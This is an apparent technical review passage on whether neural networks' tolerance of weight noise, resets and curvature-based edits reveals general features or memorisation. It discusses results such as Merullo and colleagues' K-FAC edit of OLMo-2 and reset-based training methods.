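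Correlated noise can disturb the copies without removing them. Engineers have studied it because analogue chips can disturb many neurons at once. *Fundamental aspects of noise in analog-hardware neural networks* (2019) found that a network's connections average out noise that differs between neurons but not noise that is identical in all of them. In the example above, 25 copies reduce independent noise from 0.5 to 0.1 but leave shared noise at 0.5. Such a network would tolerate five times as much independent noise as shared noise, and the square of that ratio gives the number of copies. The ratio would be the same for a memorised answer and a computed one, so this test also measures redundancy, not generality.

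Shared noise should push all copies of an answer towards the same wrong answer, because a network can become robust to a uniform shift without learning anything general. *Internal noise in hardware deep and recurrent neural networks helps with learning* (2025) reports that networks trained with noise became almost immune to noise added equally to all neurons, even when it was stronger than in training. A layer can achieve this if the weights into each neuron add up to zero, because a shift common to all the inputs then cancels out.

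These hardware studies disturbed activations. The simplest equivalent for weights is to add noise to an early layer on which all the copies depend. *Fundamental aspects of noise in analog-hardware neural networks* notes that noise from the first layer spreads through the whole system and so becomes correlated. This may be partly why Cheney and colleagues' image classifier and Lad and colleagues' language models were so sensitive to damage in their first layers.

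If the number of copies grows in proportion to a network's width, doubling the width should let the network tolerate about 40% more independent noise relative to its weights. In Doimo and colleagues' experiments, doubling the last layer from 256 to 512 neurons raised CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 95.9% to 96.1%. If noise tolerance rose by 40% over the same range, copying would explain the increase more plausibly than better features would. Copying could also have helped Zhang and colleagues' wide MNIST networks tolerate resets.

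The experimenter should repeat all these tests on a network of the same size trained on random labels. If it has as many copies and tolerates as much damage as the original network, survival is no evidence of general features. If it has fewer copies, redundancy is weak evidence for them, since a network that has to store many separate answers may have little room left for copies. *SNIP* gives this explanation some support. After 99% of its weights were removed before training, a small network could still learn the true MNIST labels but not random ones, though the method had used the true labels to choose which weights to keep, which made those labels easier to learn. *Frivolous Units* also suggests that extra width eventually gives memorising networks room for copies too, so the difference may be small in very wide networks.

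## Memorised examples inside networks that generalise

Most experiments so far compare a network that memorised with one that learned a rule, but ordinary networks usually do both. A language model may recite a software licence word for word and also draw correct conclusions from a story it has never seen. A single robustness figure averages over everything the model does, so it can hide the complete loss of one ability. Suppose one word in a thousand in a test text is part of a memorised passage, and a perturbation raises the loss on those words from 0 to 10 without affecting the rest. The average loss rises by only 0.01, so the model looks robust even though it can no longer recite the memorised passages.

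In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues perturbed a model's weights in a way aimed at memorised content. They split the weights into components, removed those with low average curvature, and measured the effect on many abilities separately.

### Estimating curvature with K-FAC

The Hessian of a large model is too big to compute. A single weight matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million weights, so its matrix of second derivatives has 256 trillion entries. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) replaces this with two much smaller matrices. For each token, a program records the activations that enter the weight matrix and the slope of the loss with respect to each of the matrix's outputs. Multiplying the activations together in pairs and averaging over all tokens gives a matrix A. Doing the same with the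 slopes gives a matrix G. The curvature is then approximately

F ≈ G ⊗ A,

where the symbol ⊗ means that every entry of G multiplies a full copy of A. Merullo and colleagues used about 20 million tokens of text. They calculated the slopes for words sampled from the model's own predictions, so this step needs no correct answers.

The eigenvectors of A are directions in the incoming activations, and those of G are directions in the outputs. Each pair of eigenvectors, v from A and u from G, defines a component of the weight matrix that maps activations along v to outputs along u. If the average squared activation along v is μ and the average squared slope of the loss along u is λ, the component's estimated curvature is λμ. A component therefore has high average curvature if inputs often activate it strongly and the loss often responds to its output.

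The weight matrix W is a sum of such components, each with the coefficient uᵀWv. Merullo and colleagues ranked the components by λμ, kept the highest-ranked ones that together held 60% of the total curvature, and set the coefficients of the rest to zero. They did this to two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers. They chose the layers and the threshold by trying different settings on passages that the model was known to recite, so the procedure needs some examples of memorised text.

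### Results of the edit

The model reproduced 99.9% of a set of training passages exactly before the edit and 3.4% after it. On historical quotations, which were not used to choose the settings, exact reproduction fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Perplexity on other text rose from 19.0 to 22.8, an increase of about 6% in the average loss. Someone who measured only the average loss would conclude that the edit had done fairly little damage.

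BalancedSubnet, which learns from a list of memorised passages which weights to switch off, left 60% of the quotations intact at a similar perplexity. The curvature edit therefore suppressed more than the passages used to tune it. But a simpler edit, which needs no data, did almost as well. It used the singular value decomposition to rank the components of a matrix by how strongly they amplify their inputs. With this edit the model recited 3.0% of the passages and 17.5% of the quotations, at a perplexity of 22.5. Curvature was hardly a better guide to memorised text in this model than component strength. It did better in the 1-billion-weight version, where 28% of the quotations survived the curvature edit and 40% survived the simpler one.

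The edit also did not erase all the memorised text. When Merullo and colleagues changed the position of the prompt within a passage, the edited model reproduced an average of 13.3 tokens exactly, up from 6.6. They do not claim to have removed memories completely, and Goodfire, the company where they work, calls the method "not yet mature" in its summary, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*.

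Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with 10% of the labels replaced at random, then removed low-curvature components from the feed-forward matrices of its first and last layers. Before the edit, the network gave 81.6% of the mislabelled training images their memorised wrong label. Afterwards, it did so for only 3.5%, and the share it labelled correctly rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. A copy trained without wrong labels reached 77.2% on new images, so the edit recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to label noise. The network had evidently learned features that could classify the mislabelled images correctly, but the memorised labels had overridden them.

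*CurvDelta* (2026) uses the same directions for a different purpose. It restricts new training to components with low average curvature and reports that models then keep more of their existing abilities. This result is consistent with the view that few inputs depend on these components, whatever they contain.

### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Earlier work associated memorised examples with high curvature, yet the edit removed memorised text by deleting low-curvature components. Networks trained on random labels are also more sensitive to noise, which seems odd if the directions they use for memorising are flat. An invented example shows how these findings can all be true.

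Suppose a network has 1,000 training examples. The loss on each example has a curvature of 100 in one private direction, which no other example uses, and a curvature of 10 in one direction that all the examples share. Averaged over the examples, the curvature is still 10 in the shared direction but only 100/1,000 = 0.1 in each private direction, because moving the weights along a private direction affects only one example. The shared direction therefore ranks first by average curvature, and the private directions rank last.

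In this illustration, each of the 1,000 private, memorised directions looks flat, with a curvature of 0.1, but together they contribute 100 to the trace of the Hessian. The shared direction contributes 10, for a total of 110. Random noise of equal size in every direction raises the loss in proportion to the trace, so about 91% of the increase comes through the memorised directions. In a network with only the shared direction, the same noise would raise the loss one eleventh as much.

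The private directions are better described as diluted in the average. Merullo and colleagues say that they "largely cancel", but the curvatures that K-FAC estimates are never negative and so cannot cancel.

K-FAC can also make rare directions look flatter than they are, because it averages the squared activations and the squared slopes separately before multiplying them. If both squares equal 10 on one example in a thousand and zero on the others, the average of their product is 0.1, as in the illustration, but the product of their averages is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

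The 91% follows from the invented numbers. In the matrices that Merullo and colleagues edited, the deleted components accounted for at most 40% of the estimated curvature, so small random noise in those matrices should do at most about 40% of its average damage through those components. The true share could be higher if K-FAC underestimates their curvature. Some of that damage would also affect other abilities, because the deleted components were used for more than reciting text.

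Some of the evidence that individual memorised examples are sharp is indirect, because two of the main studies that Merullo and colleagues cite measured how the loss curves as the input changes, not the weights. Merullo and colleagues consider this difference unimportant here, but a network that is robust to changes in one may not be robust to changes in the other.

*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar difference between the average and the individual case in image generators. Average curvature over the training images rose as the model began to memorise, but curvature did not indicate how often the model copied any particular image. In the illustration, adding the private directions to the shared one would also raise the average curvature.

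### Which abilities survived

Merullo and colleagues tested the edited language model on a wide range of tasks. Its scores were 95–106% of the original model's on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions that came with a text containing the answer. They were 74–86% on questions it had to answer from stored knowledge and 66–74% on mathematics. The table gives some of the individual scores.

| Test | Before the edit | After the edit | Share retained |
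|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |
| Computer science questions | 26.1% | 26.3% | 101% |
| Trivia questions with a source text | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| Trivia questions without one | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| School mathematics problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Counting objects in a list | 62.4% | 39.6% | 63% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 40% |
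| Reciting quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 16% |
| Reciting training passages | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3% |

Merullo and colleagues read these results as a spectrum from memorisation to reasoning. The order of the tasks depends partly on how much the model has to get right in each test. A training passage counts as recited only if the model reproduces 48 tokens in a row, while a quotation requires only eight. If the model were equally likely to get each token right, the scores of 3.4% for passages and 16.1% for quotations would correspond to about 93% and 80% per token. On that measure the edit damaged recall of quotations more than recall of passages, even though the quotations have the higher score in the table. A short sum also has far fewer tokens to get right than a 48-token passage, so its higher score does not establish that the edit damaged arithmetic less.

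A higher score after the edit does not always mean better reasoning either. Merullo and colleagues give one logic problem, the value of "False or not (True) and False", that the original model got wrong and the edited model got right. Both models wrongly evaluate "False or not (True)" as true. The edited model then combines this result with the final "False" using "and", where the original used "or", so it reaches the correct answer through invalid reasoning.

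### What the loss of arithmetic means

Arithmetic is a difficult case for any test that equates fragility with memorisation, because a general rule for it exists. Merullo and colleagues show a word problem in which the edited model reasoned exactly as the original did until the final line, where it added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. They offer two explanations for such errors. The model may have memorised individual sums, or it may calculate them by a method that depends on precise, rarely used directions in the weights. They acknowledge that this is speculation, and their experiments don't show which explanation is correct.

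A network could feasibly memorise the sums in one of their tests, which uses two-digit addition and subtraction, because there are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes an argument by Nikankin and colleagues that language models use something between a table and a rule. They call it a "bag of heuristics", a sparse set of neurons that each respond to some pattern in the numbers. One such neuron might respond whenever the answer falls within a certain range, which would help with many sums, including new ones, without carrying out the whole calculation.

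*Modular Arithmetic* found more structure than this suggests. In several models, separate groups of neurons produced each digit of an answer, and intervening on one group selectively changed its digit. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that a compact set of neurons serves the same operation in symbols, computer code and word problems. This overlap is hard to explain if the model stores each sum as a piece of text, but it is compatible with either shared heuristics or a full procedure.

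In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case for a general mechanism. They asked the language model Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. To check this, they copied part of the model's activations from the month question into an ordinary addition problem, and the model tended to answer 14. It used the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and plain sums. The addition depended on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's feed-forward neurons. These neurons form clusters, each of which computes the sum's remainder after division by a different number, such as 2, 5 or 10.

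The experimenters could change the model's answers by altering these remainders only when they made the signals many times their natural strength. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* calls this account of the mechanism "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

If the account is right, low average curvature does not always indicate memorisation. Suppose one token in a thousand of ordinary text requires addition, and a component used for every sum has a curvature of 100 on those tokens and zero on all others. Its average curvature is 0.1, the same as a private direction's in the earlier illustration. K-FAC would rank both at the bottom, and the edit would delete both. K-FAC measures how much a component matters on average over the sampled text, so it cannot distinguish a general skill that the text rarely requires from a memorised passage.

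The results for facts also point to frequency. Merullo and colleagues ranked types of fact roughly by how often the two things in each fact appear together in training text, using figures from a related model. The edit hardly affected accuracy on common types, such as the largest city of a country, but reduced accuracy on company chief executives by 78%. Both types of fact have to be stored, so the distinction between storing and reasoning cannot explain why the edit affected them differently.

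An experimenter could test the frequency explanation by estimating the curvature again on text that contains only sums. A component that serves all sums would rise to the top of the ranking, with an average curvature of 100 in the example. If the model used a separate direction for each of 1,000 sums, the average curvature of each direction would stay at 0.1.

Even a fully general method may need precise weights, because a small disturbance could spoil its answers. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates the amount carried from the columns to the right as a continuous quantity, then rounds it down. If those columns amount to 0.98 units of the current column, the carry should be 0, but an internal error of 0.03 could raise the estimate to 1.01, making the carry 1 and the digit wrong.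 The model's errors did cluster near these whole-number thresholds, and most were off by one.

Wen and colleagues did not perturb any weights, so their explanation applies to the edit only indirectly. It also doesn't fit well with the one error that Merullo and colleagues print, which is 220 where the correct sum is 260. The tens digit is off by four, which a misjudged carry would not explain.

Arithmetic in these models is not fully general either. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) mentions models that add well but do poorly when the same problems use unfamiliar symbols. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning as Use* (2026), a small Llama model trained on addition failed on numbers with more digits than those in its training data, even after its internal representation of numbers had improved. The evidence suggests that Llama-3.1-8B,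 at least, uses a mechanism that works for many sums within a familiar range. Nobody has shown that the components deleted from OLMo-2 contain such a mechanism, so the cause of its losses is still unknown.

### Layers that hold memorised examples

The components that Merullo and colleagues removed are spread across whole weight matrices. Other researchers have looked for memorised examples in particular layers by rewinding, which means resetting one layer of a trained network to its weights from an earlier point in training. Re-initialisation rewinds the layer to the start of training.

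Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, trained image networks on data in which a fraction of the labels had been shuffled. Partway through training, the networks assigned many of the images with shuffled labels to their true class. Later they learned the shuffled labels, and their test accuracy fell. In a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-100, resetting only the last convolutional layer to its weights from earlier in training reversed most of this fall. Test accuracy returned to more than 90% of its best value, although the three layers above kept their final weights.

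Stephenson and colleagues conclude that memorisation happens mainly in the later layers, and their measurements of the activations are consistent with this. In the early layers of the fully trained network, mislabelled images still lay close to other images of their true class, and the network separated them by their false labels only near the final layers.

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, reached a different conclusion. They trained residual networks and a vision transformer with 10% of the labels wrong, rewound one layer or group of layers at a time to its earlier weights, and measured accuracy separately on the correctly and incorrectly labelled training images. Rewinding the final layers had little effect on the memorised labels. The layers that mattered varied between architectures and were largely the same ones that mattered for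 the correctly labelled images.

In a stricter test, they reset one layer to its initial weights, froze the others, and retrained the reset layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, the network then gave nearly all the mislabelled images their memorised wrong labels again. Since retraining used none of the mislabelled images, the other layers must have contained enough information to produce the wrong labels. A failure to recover those labels would be harder to interpret, because retraining can reach a different solution. For one layer of an MNIST network, for example, accuracy on the mislabelled images rose above 70% during retraining but ended below 10%.

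The two papers used different architectures and different amounts of label noise, and Stephenson and colleagues trained for up to 1,000 epochs while Maini and colleagues trained for 50. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that when a network has memorised false labels, the true classes can still be recovered from its layers without changing its weights. So if test accuracy recovers after a layer is rewound, that layer did not necessarily hold the memorised labels. It may have held only the weights that let those labels override features still present elsewhere in the network.

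### Neurons that hold memorised examples

Maini and colleagues also switched off individual neurons (whole feature maps in convolutional layers), one after another, until the network's prediction for an image changed. They did this for 1,000 correctly labelled and 1,000 mislabelled images, each time choosing the neuron that mattered most to that image and least to the others. In a small residual network trained on CIFAR-10, this took an average of 5.1 neurons for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. In both cases, the neurons were spread over many layers.

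So memorised answers were easier to break than learned ones inside a single network, as premise 2 predicts. But the number of neurons it takes to break an answer doesn't show how many store it. An answer that depended on 100 neurons working together could break if just one were lost. Small margins could also explain part of the difference, as they could for networks trained on random labels.

Training can make memorised content easier to locate. Maini and colleagues trained networks in which some neurons were always active and others were active only for particular examples assigned to them. Switching off this second group after training on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy on mislabelled images from 99.3% to 3.1%, and on correctly labelled training images from 99.9% to 90.8%. Many of the correctly labelled images that the network then misclassified were ambiguous or unusual, so it may have memorised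 those too.

Language models have been harder to divide in this way. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes an attempt to train a model so that repeated passages changed only one set of neurons and all other text changed only the rest. The model performed worse than a standard one even with every neuron in place, and the longer it trained, the more removing the neurons reserved for memorisation harmed its predictions on new text. To perform well, the model needed some neurons that learned from both kinds of text, and nothing prevents those neurons from memorising.

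*LACUNA* (2026) can be used to check methods that claim to find memorised content. It trained language models on a set of personal details while allowing only chosen weights to change, so the details must be stored in those weights. Models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights failed to memorise the details to a usable degree when 1% or 2% of their weights could change, but succeeded with 5%. These percentages apply to training under this restriction, and an unrestricted model might spread the same details over more or fewer weights. Running the K-FAC edit on a *LACUNA* model would show whether the edit removes the weights that store the details or only disrupts recitation by changing other weights.

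### Testing one behaviour at a time

An experimenter who wants to know whether a network learned general features needs to name a specific behaviour and measure that behaviour's robustness separately. An average over tests can mislead as badly as an average over words. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks, the edited OLMo-2 model kept 95% of its average score (47.5%, down from 49.9%) but lost more than a third of its ability to count objects.

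Comparing behaviours within one network avoids the need to train a second model on random labels, because memorised passages or deliberately mislabelled examples can serve as the control. It also makes the rescaling problem less serious, because every behaviour is tested under the same change to the same weights. If noise that stops the network reciting memorised passages has little effect on its accuracy on new logic problems, differences between networks in architecture, training time or overall weight scale cannot explain the result.

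The experimenter should also match the behaviours on answer length, on accuracy and margins before the perturbation, and on how often the training data called for each one. She should test random noise as well as an edit such as K-FAC, because such an edit selects components by their average importance and so favours common behaviours from the start.

Without such matching, the comparison can mistake generalisation for memorisation, or the reverse. OLMo-2 lost much of its arithmetic, which might rest on a general procedure, but kept its knowledge of the largest city in each country, which it could only have memorised.

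## Training with noise or resets to obtain general features

If tolerating weight changes and having general features are causally linked, training a network to tolerate such changes should make its features more general. Researchers have disturbed weights during training in two ways. Some add noise at every step, so the network has to work with altered weights. Others periodically reset part of the network and retrain it, so it can lose an ability and relearn it from the training data. The inference from robustness to general features concerns networks that keep working without retraining, and only adding noise trains for that directly.

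### Random noise at every step

Training with random noise works like SAM, but replaces the uphill trial step with freshly sampled noise. Jacobson and colleagues note that training with noise, unlike SAM, has not consistently improved test accuracy.

Their own experiments on CIFAR-100 measure accuracy with and without noise separately. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly at different levels of noise in the trained weights.

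| Training method | No noise | Noise of 0.02 | Noise of 0.05 | Noise of 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.3 | 77.2 | 56.2 | 47.1 |
| Random noise of 0.05 | 78.7 | 77.7 | 70.4 | 56.6 |
| Random noise of 0.08 | 77.1 | 76.2 | 71.0 | 61.4 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.2 | 81.2 | 78.7 | 64.4 | 53.6 |

Training with noise of 0.08 raised accuracy under the strongest test noise by 14 percentage points but lowered accuracy without test noise by 2 points. The more robust network therefore generalised slightly worse in the usual sense. SAM raised both accuracies, but it improved accuracy under strong noise less than training with random noise did, so the gain in robustness doesn't predict the gain in generalisation.

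Within a single run of ordinary training, accuracy under noise peaked and then declined, while accuracy without noise kept rising until training converged.

A network can become robust to this noise without learning better features. The noise is proportional to the largest weight in each filter, so a filter can reduce it by spreading its weights more evenly, which is another case of redundancy. Suppose a filter has nine inputs, all equal to 1, and the noise is 7% of its largest weight. With one weight of 1 and eight of 0, the filter's output is 1, and the noise moves it by about 0.21. With nine weights of 1/9, the output is still 1, but the noise moves it by only 0.023. Jacobson and colleagues did not test whether their networks became robust in this way, or whether their features transferred to other tasks.

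### Resetting the upper layers in turn

In *The Impact of Reinitialization on Generalization in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alabdulmohsin, Maennel and Keysers (2021) reset layers during training because lower layers tend to learn general features and upper layers tend to specialise. They divide a network into blocks and work upwards. In round k, they rescale the weights of the lowest k blocks to their initial overall size, insert a normalisation step after block k, and randomly reinitialise every layer above it. They then retrain the whole network.

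Layer-wise resets were first tested on artificial data in which the general features were known. Each input had 128 numbers, of which the first three encoded one of eight classes and the other 125 were random. After 1,800 steps on 256 examples, an ordinarily trained network classified the whole training set correctly but only 50.7% of the test set. With layer-wise resets and the same number of steps, test accuracy was 72.3%. Resetting a random subset of the weights worked about as well (72.9%), so the order of the layers was not essential here.

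The resets may not have been essential either. On a harder version of the task, with moderate weight decay, ordinary training reached 54%, the full method reached 85%, and rescaling the weights without resetting any reached 89%. But with half as much weight decay, the full method reached 82% and rescaling alone only 67%. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues report that rescaling alone generally gives only modest gains on natural images.

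They then compared methods on 12 image datasets and four architectures, giving the ordinary networks as many training steps as the reset ones. On photographs of 200 bird species, layer-wise resets raised test accuracy from 5.5% to 9.8% for VGG16 and from 8.5% to 10.6% for ResNet50, but did not change the smallest network's accuracy. They found no apparent benefit on large datasets.

Networks trained with layer-wise resets also lost less training accuracy when Gaussian noise disturbed their weights. The resets improved both robustness and generalisation, as we would expect if the two were causally linked. But they also increased the margins on the training examples. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues suggest that in the final round the network soon classifies every training example correctly and spends the remaining steps widening its margins. Since wide margins alone can make a network robust,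 the resets could have improved robustness and generalisation separately.

### Forgetting and relearning

Zhou, Vani and colleagues (2022), in *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, offer a more general explanation of why resets help. Their forget-and-relearn hypothesis is that a partial reset removes memorised details more than it removes shared features, and that retraining then strengthens whatever proves useful every time.

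The first half of the hypothesis applies premise 2 within one network. To test it, they trained a small network on MNIST with 10% of the labels randomised. At each training step they copied the network, reset some of the copy's weights and measured its training accuracy without retraining it. The copy lost more accuracy on the mislabelled digits than on the others, even when the original network's predictions matched the training labels in both groups.

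They found the same pattern with a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, using only training images that it classified correctly. After they re-initialised a random 20% of its weights, it classified 45.6% of the easy images correctly but only 17.9% of the hard ones. However, they defined hard images as those with the smallest margins, and classifications with small margins are easy to overturn anyway. The result for mislabelled digits doesn't depend on that definition, although margins may have differed there too.

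In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues used a network that named 32 objects with two symbols each. For half of the objects, one symbol stood for the shape and the other for the colour. The other half had arbitrary names. Every weight perturbation they tried damaged the arbitrary names more than the rule-based ones. This comparison is fairer than most because the names are equally long, but each rule-based symbol appeared in training with several objects and each arbitrary name with only one, so frequency could explain part of the difference.

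To test whether relearning helps, they trained an 18-layer residual network on five small image datasets and gave its later layers new random weights every 200 epochs. They also tested knowledge evolution, an earlier method that resets the same fifth of the filters each time. The table shows test accuracy (%) after ten additional rounds of 200 epochs, with a network trained for one round for comparison.

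| Dataset | One round | Eleven rounds, no resets | Knowledge evolution | Later layers reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 51.0 | 66.9 | 63.3 | 70.9 |
| Birds | 58.9 | 70.5 | 66.5 | 72.5 |
| Aircraft | 57.2 | 65.3 | 63.3 | 70.8 |
| Indoor scenes | 56.0 | 61.3 | 59.6 | 64.4 |
| Dogs | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.9 | 68.5 |

Longer training without resets accounts for between 52% and 85% of the improvement in the last column. The resets added 2 to 6 percentage points. They gave no consistent gain on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which have more images per class. On TinyImageNet, training with resets reached 56.9%, compared with 54.4% after one round and 49.3% after equally long training without resets. The one-round result is the fairer baseline there, because training longer without resets made the result worse.

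Zhou and colleagues then tested which layers had improved. When they froze the early layers after the first round and retrained only the later ones, accuracy on the flowers barely changed. When they instead gave most of the later layers new random weights each round and froze them, training the early layers improved accuracy substantially. The improvement was much smaller if the frozen layers had the same random weights every round. Early layers therefore seem to benefit from training alongside varied later layers, which is the best evidence here that resets can improve the features themselves.

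The amount of forgetting also matters. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a network that forgets too little returns to its old solution, while one that forgets too much cannot build on earlier rounds. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) reports that an intermediate amount can maximise learning efficiency, though learning efficiently is not the same as learning general features.

### Resets compared with ordinary regularisation

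Most training recipes already include regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage a network from fitting accidental details of its training set. To find out whether resets add anything to these, Zaidi, Berariu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Re-initialization Work?*, trained more than 15,000 image networks, keeping the number of training steps equal. They mostly used a method called Shrink & Perturb, which at intervals replaces the weights w with

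0.4w + 0.1w<sub>new</sub>,

where w<sub>new</sub> is a fresh set of random initial weights. The table gives test accuracy (%). "Full regularisation" means altered training images, weight decay and a learning rate that falls gradually.

| Dataset | No regularisation | The same with resets | Full regularisation | The same with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.8 | 88.8 | 95.0 | 94.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.5 | 63.1 | 77.9 | 77.5 |
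| TinyImageNet | 39.6 | 41.5 | 59.1 | 59.0 |

Resets clearly helped when networks were trained without other regularisation, but gave no benefit when they were already heavily regularised. Layer-wise resets followed the same pattern on both CIFAR datasets. Smaller weights are a likely reason for the benefit, because Shrink & Perturb without weight decay produced weights of about the same overall size as ordinary training with weight decay.

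Resets also compensated for badly chosen settings. With a low learning rate and no weight decay, ordinary training reached 67.6% on CIFAR-100, while Shrink & Perturb stayed above 73% at every setting tried. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used the same settings for most of their comparisons. Those settings may have suited some of the ordinary networks poorly, which would have exaggerated the advantage of resets.

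However, weight size and ordinary regularisation cannot fully explain the benefit of resets. When Zaidi and colleagues randomised 20% or 40% of the training labels, resets improved accuracy on correctly labelled test images even with full regularisation. On TinyImageNet with 40% random labels, the gain exceeded 15 points when they also trained the network in each round to imitate its predictions from the previous round. Stopping training earlier did not close the gap between ordinary training and resets.

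They suspect that resets help here because networks learn mislabelled examples late, so each reset interrupts memorisation before the network fits those examples confidently. If so, resets favour general features by leaving the network too little time to memorise, whether or not those features survive a reset.

### Resetting word embeddings

The experiments above measure generality by test accuracy on the same task. Chen, Marchisio and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting*, measured transfer to new languages, which is closer to Yosinski and colleagues' definition of generality. They reset a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words and parts of words in its first layer. They never reset the rest of the model, which they call the body.

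They trained RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer model, on English text for 125,000 steps and reset its embeddings to random values every 1,000 steps. To adapt the model to another language, they froze the body (all the weights except the embeddings) and learned new embeddings from 5 million tokens of text in that language. Separately, they trained the body on an English task with the English embeddings frozen. They then combined this body with the new embeddings and tested the model on the same task in the other language.

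| Test | Ordinary model, other languages | With resets, other languages | Ordinary model, English | With resets, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 53.3 | 62.7 | 86.1 | 85.1 |
| MLQA (answering questions about a text) | 34.3 | 43.4 | 78.9 | 78.3 |
| XQuAD (answering questions about a text) | 36.1 | 49.0 | – | – |

The scores for XNLI are accuracies, and the other scores measure overlap with the correct answer. Resets helped most with languages unlike English. On XNLI, they raised accuracy from 35.3% to 59.7% in Thai, where the ordinary model was close to guessing, but lowered it from 65.8% to 62.8% in Vietnamese.

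Chen and colleagues hypothesise that resets force the body to learn abstract reasoning, because it can't rely on shortcuts tied to particular embeddings. But the body was also trained with new embeddings about 125 times before it was given a new language. This repetition may instead have made it easier to learn embeddings that work with the body, without making the body's features more general.

Earlier results with ordinary models somewhat support the second explanation. With much more text in the new languages, such models averaged 66–67% on XNLI, above the 62.7% that resets achieved with 5 million tokens. An ordinary body therefore already has features that work for other languages, but using them requires enough text to learn suitable embeddings. An experimenter could distinguish the explanations by adapting both the ordinary and the reset-trained model with plentiful text. If the gap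 between them disappeared, it would mean that the resets had mainly made embeddings easier to learn.

Two papers from 2024 extend the method. *Exploring Pretraining via Active Forgetting for Improving Cross Lingual Transfer* applies it to decoder-only models, which generate text one token at a time. *Dual Process Learning* uses embedding resets temporarily. With these resets, its models learned a general method for handling rare or unseen tokens from their context, while still memorising information about common ones.

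### Surviving a reset and relearning after it

After each embedding reset, the loss of Chen and colleagues' model rose sharply, then fell as the model learned new embeddings. Shrink & Perturb also made accuracy drop suddenly and then recover quickly. Neither network maintained its performance when perturbed. The resets did not disturb the features in the body, or in the early layers when only later layers were reset.

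Relearning a feature after every reset is also limited evidence that the feature is general, because the training data are the same each time. In the earlier example of cows that always stand on grass, a network could relearn after each reset to identify cows by the grass. Repeated resets favour features that are easy to learn on the training data from many starting points, and some of those features will fail on other data.

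Knowledge evolution comes closest to training a network to survive resets without retraining. On the flower photographs, resetting a fifth of the filters stopped lowering training accuracy after the first two rounds. Yet on all five datasets in the table, it did worse than equally long training without resets. With a different regulariser it did better than that training on three of the five, but resetting the later layers instead, which made the network forget more, gave higher accuracy on all five. Zhou and colleagues note that with enough training, the filters due for resetting come to contribute nothing. A network can therefore survive a predictable reset by learning not to use the weights that will change.

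Accuracy measured immediately after a reset can also overstate how much a network has lost. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) distinguishes a loss of access shared by all old facts from a slower erosion of each fact, and notes that linear probes often recover tasks that a network's outputs no longer solve. An experimenter should therefore probe the layers before any retraining, then count how many examples the network needs to recover. The control is to retrain the same layers on top of an untrained body. If the network with the trained body needs far fewer examples, that body kept something useful. Testing the recovered network on a different task would show whether what it kept was general.
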